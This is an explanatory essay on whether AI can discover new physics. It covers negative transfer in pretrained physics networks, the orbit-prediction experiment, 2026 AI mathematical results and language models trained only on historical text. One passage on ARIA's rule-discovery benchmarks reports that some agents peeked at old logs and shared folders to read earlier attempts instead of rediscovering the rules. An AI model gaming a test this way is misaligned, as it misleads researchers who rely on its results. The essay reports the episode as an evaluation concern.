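Other groups pretrain on many kinds of fluid flow. One example is Walrus, which McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues introduced in 2025 as a foundation model for continuum dynamics, the physics of fluids and other continuous materials. Fluids offer an easy way to see how the JCAP problem could arise elsewhere. Suppose a fluid moves in a simple wave with wavenumber k, and both viscosity ν and a uniform drag α slow it down. The speed then falls as

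u(t) = u(0) × exp[−(νk² + α)t].

A single wave's decay rate gives only the sum νk² + α, where ν is viscosity, k is the wavenumber and α is drag. A model pretrained on flows without drag could learn to infer viscosity from the decay rate alone, and would then attribute the effect of drag to extra viscosity. Comparing two waves of different lengths is enough to separate the effects, but the model would have to learn to do this. Training on a wide variety of flows would prevent the mistake only if some of them included drag.

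### The orbit experiment

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

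The researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting stars. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million weights, and its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then fine-tuned the model to give the force on each planet. When they supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the predicted forces followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. All five were wrong, and three didn't include the distance.

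This is strong evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, but it doesn't show negative transfer. The main comparison model was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law. To show that pretraining did harm, the researchers would have needed to compare the force predictions with those of a transformer trained from scratch on the same examples.

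The comparison may also have been somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its path reveals almost nothing about m₁. The star's slight wobble could reveal it, but Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 AU, and each bin was about 0.014 AU wide. But missing masses can't explain all of the failure, because a model that could infer the acceleration but not the planet's mass should still have predicted a force that weakens with distance.

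Vafa and colleagues did include untrained networks in a test with the board game Othello. They pretrained five types of network to predict legal moves, then fine-tuned them on arbitrary labels for board positions. All five were worse than their untrained versions at giving different answers for different boards. The transformer's score fell from 0.84 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Most of the pretrained networks were better at giving the same answer for identical boards. The networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, which they had not needed to tell apart during pretraining.

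### A reply: change how the model sees the data

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Positions were divided into bins, so neighboring positions started out as unrelated symbols. Even after training, Liu and colleagues could recover coordinates from the symbols with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

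Liu and colleagues therefore used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. The reason for this last change comes from Newton's laws, which give the next position approximately as

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration. Two past positions are enough, provided that the model works out the acceleration.

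| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model could fit an ellipse to 100 past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. It couldn't do this with only two positions, and information about the force appeared inside the network instead. The model given 100 positions also made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favored Kepler's approach.

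The reply shows that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces, but it answers only part of the original question. Liu and colleagues looked for the force with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values matches a chosen quantity. A probe can show that a network contains the information, but not that it would use the information when fine-tuned for a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues also used simpler orbits, with a single planet and the same stellar mass every time. They chose a history of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and researchers looking for an unknown law would not have that knowledge.

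### Similarity or degeneracy?

Gains were most reliable when the new task involved predicting the same quantities as pretraining and new examples were scarce. The similarity between the two tasks predicts the size of the gains fairly well. In the tests by Yamamoto and Bayer, the benefit of pretraining fell steadily as the physics of the two tasks diverged, and pretraining on text gave almost no benefit for neutrino events.

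The similarity between the pretraining data and the new data is a poor predictor of whether pretraining will do harm. A universe with massive neutrinos is very similar to a ΛCDM universe, yet pretraining worsened the estimates of σ8 and Mν in the JCAP study. Jets and neutrino events have much less in common, and pretraining helped a little. In the jet-generation test, pretraining did harm even though the data were nearly identical.

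Degeneracy explains the neutrino case better, and Krishnaraj and colleagues make it their main explanation. But it also predicts harm where none occurred. The degeneracy between σ8 and ns was harmless in CAMELS because pretraining had covered both parameters, and the one between gas and σ8 caused no visible harm in small simulation boxes. Degeneracy in the physical sense also doesn't explain the jet results, where the tasks differed and the theory's parameters were not involved.

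A broader rule, which fits more of the cases, is that harm is likely when the new task depends on a distinction that pretraining did not require. A network trained on ΛCDM simulations does not need to distinguish whether weak small-scale clustering comes from a low σ8 or from heavy neutrinos. A classifier can discard what all jets share, and an Othello network can ignore differences between boards that allow the same moves. When a network estimates physical parameters, the problem takes the form of degeneracy with a parameter missing from pretraining. For a cosmologist, such a degeneracy is therefore a better warning than dissimilarity that a particular estimate may suffer, although so far only the neutrino tests show this kind of harm directly.

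## What does this mean for the hope that AI will discover new physics?

The JCAP result is only weak evidence about whether AI will discover new physics. Krishnaraj and colleagues tested small networks that estimate a fixed list of quantities, while most of the hope now rests on language models and on agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results. Their track record is better evidence. In 2026 they overturned two mathematical claims that many experts believed, but their best results in physics are calculations and designs within accepted theories. No AI system has yet established a departure from ΛCDM or the Standard Model of particle physics.

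### The case for hope

The hopeful argument is that discovery depends on broad knowledge. A physicist reads only a small part of the literature, so a useful connection between two fields can go unnoticed for decades. A language model can learn from far more of the literature. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that very capable AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He was more cautious about fundamental physics, because particle physicists lack the data to choose between the theories they already have.

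Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026) describes a more theoretical version, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has championed. Schmidhuber treats discovery as a search for a short program that reproduces the observations. Newton's law of gravity is a good example, since one formula and a few starting values can replace long tables of planetary positions. Language models already learn to do something related. If a model gives the next word a probability p, a program can store that word in about

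−log₂ p

bits, so better prediction means shorter storage. A system that keeps improving at prediction might therefore arrive at the laws behind the data. But this doesn't always happen, as Vafa and colleagues found with a model that predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law.

Some physicists also expect AI to take on more of the research process. In *AI's black box problem* (2026), a Physics World feature, Malone interviewed Admir Greljo, a particle theorist at the University of Basel. Greljo doesn't expect fully autonomous AI scientists soon but sees no fundamental reason why they could not exist. He argues that people could check such a system by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, can easily imagine AI carrying out a whole research project with a person guiding it, much as a senior researcher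 guides a PhD student.

### The case for doubt

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, expects current methods to produce "a country of yes-men on servers". In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he compares language models to students who excel at exams because they can tell what answer the examiner wants. He argues that breakthroughs often begin when someone rejects part of what everyone has learned, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun.

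Wolf also wrote that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, a claim that now looks out of date. But in the same essay he predicted that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said this would not change his mind. He thinks the hard part is asking the question, and a proof answers a question that someone else has asked.

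Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the stronger claim that a language model could not have invented the assumptions behind general relativity. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction derives consequences from a rule, induction infers a rule from many examples, and abduction invents a hypothesis to explain an observation. A model might have deduced the consequences of general relativity if someone had given it Einstein's assumptions. But Zahavy argues that the assumptions themselves required abduction, because there was too little data to infer them from and no earlier premise to deduce them from.

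This is a good argument that general relativity did not come from finding patterns in measurements, but a weaker one that a language model can't make such a step. Models also learn from text in which scientists explain how they arrived at their hypotheses, and they may learn to invent explanations from those examples. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving AI a model of the physical world that it can use for thought experiments.

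In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI examples of the first two but put only a question mark under the third. They also think the most visible work is moving in the wrong direction. Early programs searched for explicit equations, while recent successes such as the weather model GraphCast predict accurately without providing any. An experiment can contradict a theory's assumptions, but when a model with no explicit assumptions fails, researchers can only retrain it. The JCAP study offers a small example, because the researchers couldn't tell from the errors on neutrino mass what had caused them and needed SHAP to look for the cause.

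Malone raises the related worry that AI could make discoveries that nobody understands. This seems manageable for measurements. Physicists used machine learning in the search for the Higgs boson, and without it they would have needed 15% to 125% more data to reach the same sensitivity. Sutherland considers reproducibility more important than being able to interpret a model, and Caterina Doglioni, who works on the ATLAS experiment, points to the large committees that review the experiment's results. A theory that nobody understood would be a bigger problem, since explanation is much of what physicists want from a theory.

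### How strong is the pull of accepted theory?

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much accepted theory should count against a new one:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under the new theory than under the old one. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes basing the initial odds on how well a theory fits established principles. General relativity would have started at a severe disadvantage if judged by the physics of 1900, but ahead of Newton's theory if judged by the principles that physicists had confirmed by 1915.

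Even a severe disadvantage can be overcome with good data. Suppose that the initial odds are 1,000 to 1 against the new theory, which then predicts a measurement exactly while the old theory misses it by z standard deviations. With Gaussian errors the likelihood ratio is exp(z²/2), so the odds become even at

z = √(2 ln 1000) ≈ 3.7.

A bias toward accepted theory matters most when data are scarce, and in the JCAP study the harm was greatest with the fewest neutrino simulations.

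People have this bias too. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign of the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, many physicists kept believing in the ether anyway, and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide it. An AI system can therefore be useful despite being biased, but it would help if its biases differed from those of physicists.

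### How far the JCAP result carries over

The researchers in the JCAP study chose a different summary of the data, proposed another parameter and questioned whether σ8 was the right explanation. The small networks they trained could not do any of this. An agent could in principle do the same work by writing a simulation with massive neutrinos, training a second network from scratch and comparing the errors parameter by parameter.

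The training data also differ. None of the universes used for pretraining had massive neutrinos, whereas a language model's training text is likely to include papers on neutrino mass, altered gravity and theories that physicists have abandoned. That text probably also includes the idea that heavy neutrinos can look like a low σ8. An effect that nobody has written about would be a closer parallel to the JCAP experiment. The study gives some reason for concern about such effects, but it doesn't estimate how often a language model would explain them away.

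The result applies more directly to the tools that agents use. An agent analyzing a galaxy survey would probably train small networks like these, because they are quick and accurate. If it pretrained them on ΛCDM to save computation and checked only the total error, it could get a worse estimate of neutrino mass without noticing. Its later reasoning would then start from a poor measurement, even if it was willing to doubt ΛCDM.

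Agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to accepted theory. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tests whether agents can work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds by experiment. In early runs, some agents that could see old logs or shared folders tried to inspect previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. A researcher who saw only the final answer might have mistaken it for a discovery.

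Test scores also depend on how attempts are counted. In one of its two benchmarks, ARIA gives each model three tries at each world and reports the best. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent try would succeed at least once in three tries about 66% of the time. Reporting the best try is a reasonable way to measure what an agent can do when someone can recognize the right answer, but it is less useful for a real search in which nobody can. The other benchmark uses 50 attempts to show how much the results vary.

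### Two mathematical results from 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows more slowly than

n^(1 + ε)

for every positive ε, however small. The disproof means that, for some fixed ε, there are arrangements with more pairs than this for arbitrarily large n. Nine outside mathematicians verified it, according to The Decoder's report that month.

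In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves up to three variables. The hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some positive constant c. The AI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation and reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm without human input.

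These results show that training on expert opinion doesn't prevent a system from overturning it. Theorists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, so the training text probably favored it heavily. The Erdős result also supports the argument from broad knowledge. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the orbit experiment, calls the Erdős result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force. But he adds that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, which he considers different from what Einstein did.

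Drawing conclusions about physics from these results is harder. People had already posed both problems, and the obvious alternative in each case was that the claim was false, but a cosmologist who doubts ΛCDM has to choose among countless alternatives, most of which nobody has written down.

Mathematicians can also check an answer by proof, and cheap checking makes a bias toward accepted ideas much less harmful. Suppose that a model proposes the right unorthodox idea in only one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that it does so at least once is

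1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%,

and a proof checker can reject the failures. A proof in physics establishes what follows from a theory's assumptions, but only measurements can show whether the universe obeys them. Data are a much less reliable filter than a proof checker. The preference for evolving dark energy in the DESI and CMB data, for example, is of a size that chance would produce about 0.7% of the time. If an AI tested 5,000 wrong theories against data and accepted any that reached this level, about 35 would pass. A system that produces more theories therefore needs stronger evidence for each.

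Such evidence can take years to arrive. General relativity explained a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit as soon as Einstein completed the theory in 1915. But its prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure, was not confirmed until the eclipse of 1919. Standards of evidence also differ across physics, as Smidt (2026) points out in *Physics Is Different*, so there is no single point at which an AI's suggestion becomes a discovery.

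### AI results in physics

One of the clearest theoretical results concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied a scattering amplitude, which determines how likely particles are to interact in a particular way. Physicists had often assumed this amplitude was zero. The human researchers identified the exception and worked out very complicated expressions by hand for cases with up to six gluons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, and another OpenAI model then proved it.

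The AI did a substantial part of that work, but the formula follows from the existing theory of gluons. It also applies to special arrangements of momentum that can't occur in ordinary spacetime, so no collider could test it directly. Shalyt and colleagues put language models' work on scattering amplitudes in the category of new equations, one step below a new framework. The same category includes a candidate formula, found by a program using symbolic regression, that uses the mass of nearby cosmic structures to predict how concentrated dark matter is.

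AI has also designed experiments. *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (2026), published in Nature in September, explores searches through huge numbers of hardware configurations, which can find entirely new layouts. Some outperform human designs, according to Leong's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (2026). People still have to decide what the experiment should measure and what counts as a better design. As with the mathematical results, a computer can score each proposal quickly. Better instruments could lead to new physics even if the AI that designed them had no information about it.

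Observations have yielded less. Anomaly searches at colliders have not found a new particle, according to Malone, and people must still judge whether an unusual event comes from new physics or from the detector. *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI* is sceptical of the whole field and calls AI's measurable impact modest outside a few high-profile areas. That understates AI's impact on mathematics in 2026, but it fairly describes the search for new fundamental physics.

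Automated laboratories could produce evidence faster in some fields. Malone describes A-Lab, which ran 355 experiments in 17 days in 2023 and made 41 materials that its developers considered new, although other chemists later disputed how many were. Cosmologists can't speed up their work this way because they have to wait for telescopes to provide the data for better maps of the universe.

### Training a model only on the past

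Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI can make a discovery like Einstein's. Developers would train a model only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 张 dates the proposal to a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 TIME profile of Hassabis for the idea.

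The choice of cutoff year matters because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over a small region. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have to finish general relativity, which Einstein had already begun, while a model with a 1900 cutoff would also have to find those two starting points.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried the harder version with a model called Machina Mirabilis, trained on text from before 1900. According to 张, Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed, and it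 tended to imitate the language of old texts without grasping how the phenomena were connected.

Nick Levine and his colleagues built a larger model, talkie, from text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) lists testing the model on later inventions and discoveries as one possible use. So far the model has shown only a limited ability to go beyond the knowledge of its period. After seeing example programs in Python, a modern programming language, it could write a few simple ones. Once, it turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

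Luo and colleagues compared several such models with their own, TypewriterLM. The table gives some of their results. GPT-1900 appears to be Hla's model under another name. The science questions are school-level multiple-choice, mostly with four options. The last two columns show how often a model could give correct information about historical events before and after its cutoff.

| Model | Text up to | Weights | Easy science | Harder science | Earlier events | Later events |
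|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so its failure to invent quantum mechanics is almost no evidence of whether a more capable model could. The modern questions put models trained on old text at some disadvantage, but these models are also weak because old text is scarce and often badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

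The available text is also poorly suited to physics. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of the material used for TypewriterLM, and the collection is in English. Einstein published his main papers of the period in German, so the model would have missed his ideas unless an English book described them. A fair version of the 1911 test would need scientific journals from several countries.

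### How later knowledge leaks in

A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge keeps getting into the training data. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looks for anachronisms, yet talkie can still produce some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one leak to library records that date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be dated before 1913. This is how TypewriterLM learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

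The low figures in the last column of the table are less reassuring than they look, because the models also recall few events from before their cutoffs. If talkie recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, the share of later events in its training data would be about

0.9% / 53.3% ≈ 1.7%.

The same calculation gives about 3% for TypewriterLM. These are rough estimates, since a model probably recalls an event less often if only a few stray documents mention it. Even one leaked textbook chapter on relativity could spoil the Einstein test.

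Later knowledge can also enter after the main training. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions using examples written by a modern model, and Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned from such examples. Its one promising answer, the remark about pulses of light, is difficult to credit because it could draw on them. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers built from the words of a historical passage and a short list of common function words. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces for a model, can also leak later knowledge. *SciTBERT* (2026) explains that a tokenizer built from later text may use fewer pieces for terms that became common after the cutoff. A model trained only on text from before physicists adopted the word "photon" could then receive that word as a single piece.

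Other tests try to avoid the problem without recreating the past. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without their usual terminology, so that a model can't match a familiar name to its answer. The answer may still be in the model's training data, however, and a capable model might recognize the puzzle. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) instead uses invented worlds, whose laws can't be found in older documents, and tests separate steps in the reasoning that led from Kepler to Newton and Einstein. But the designer of such a world has already decided that there is a law to find and which observations to provide, which nobody had done for Einstein in 1911.
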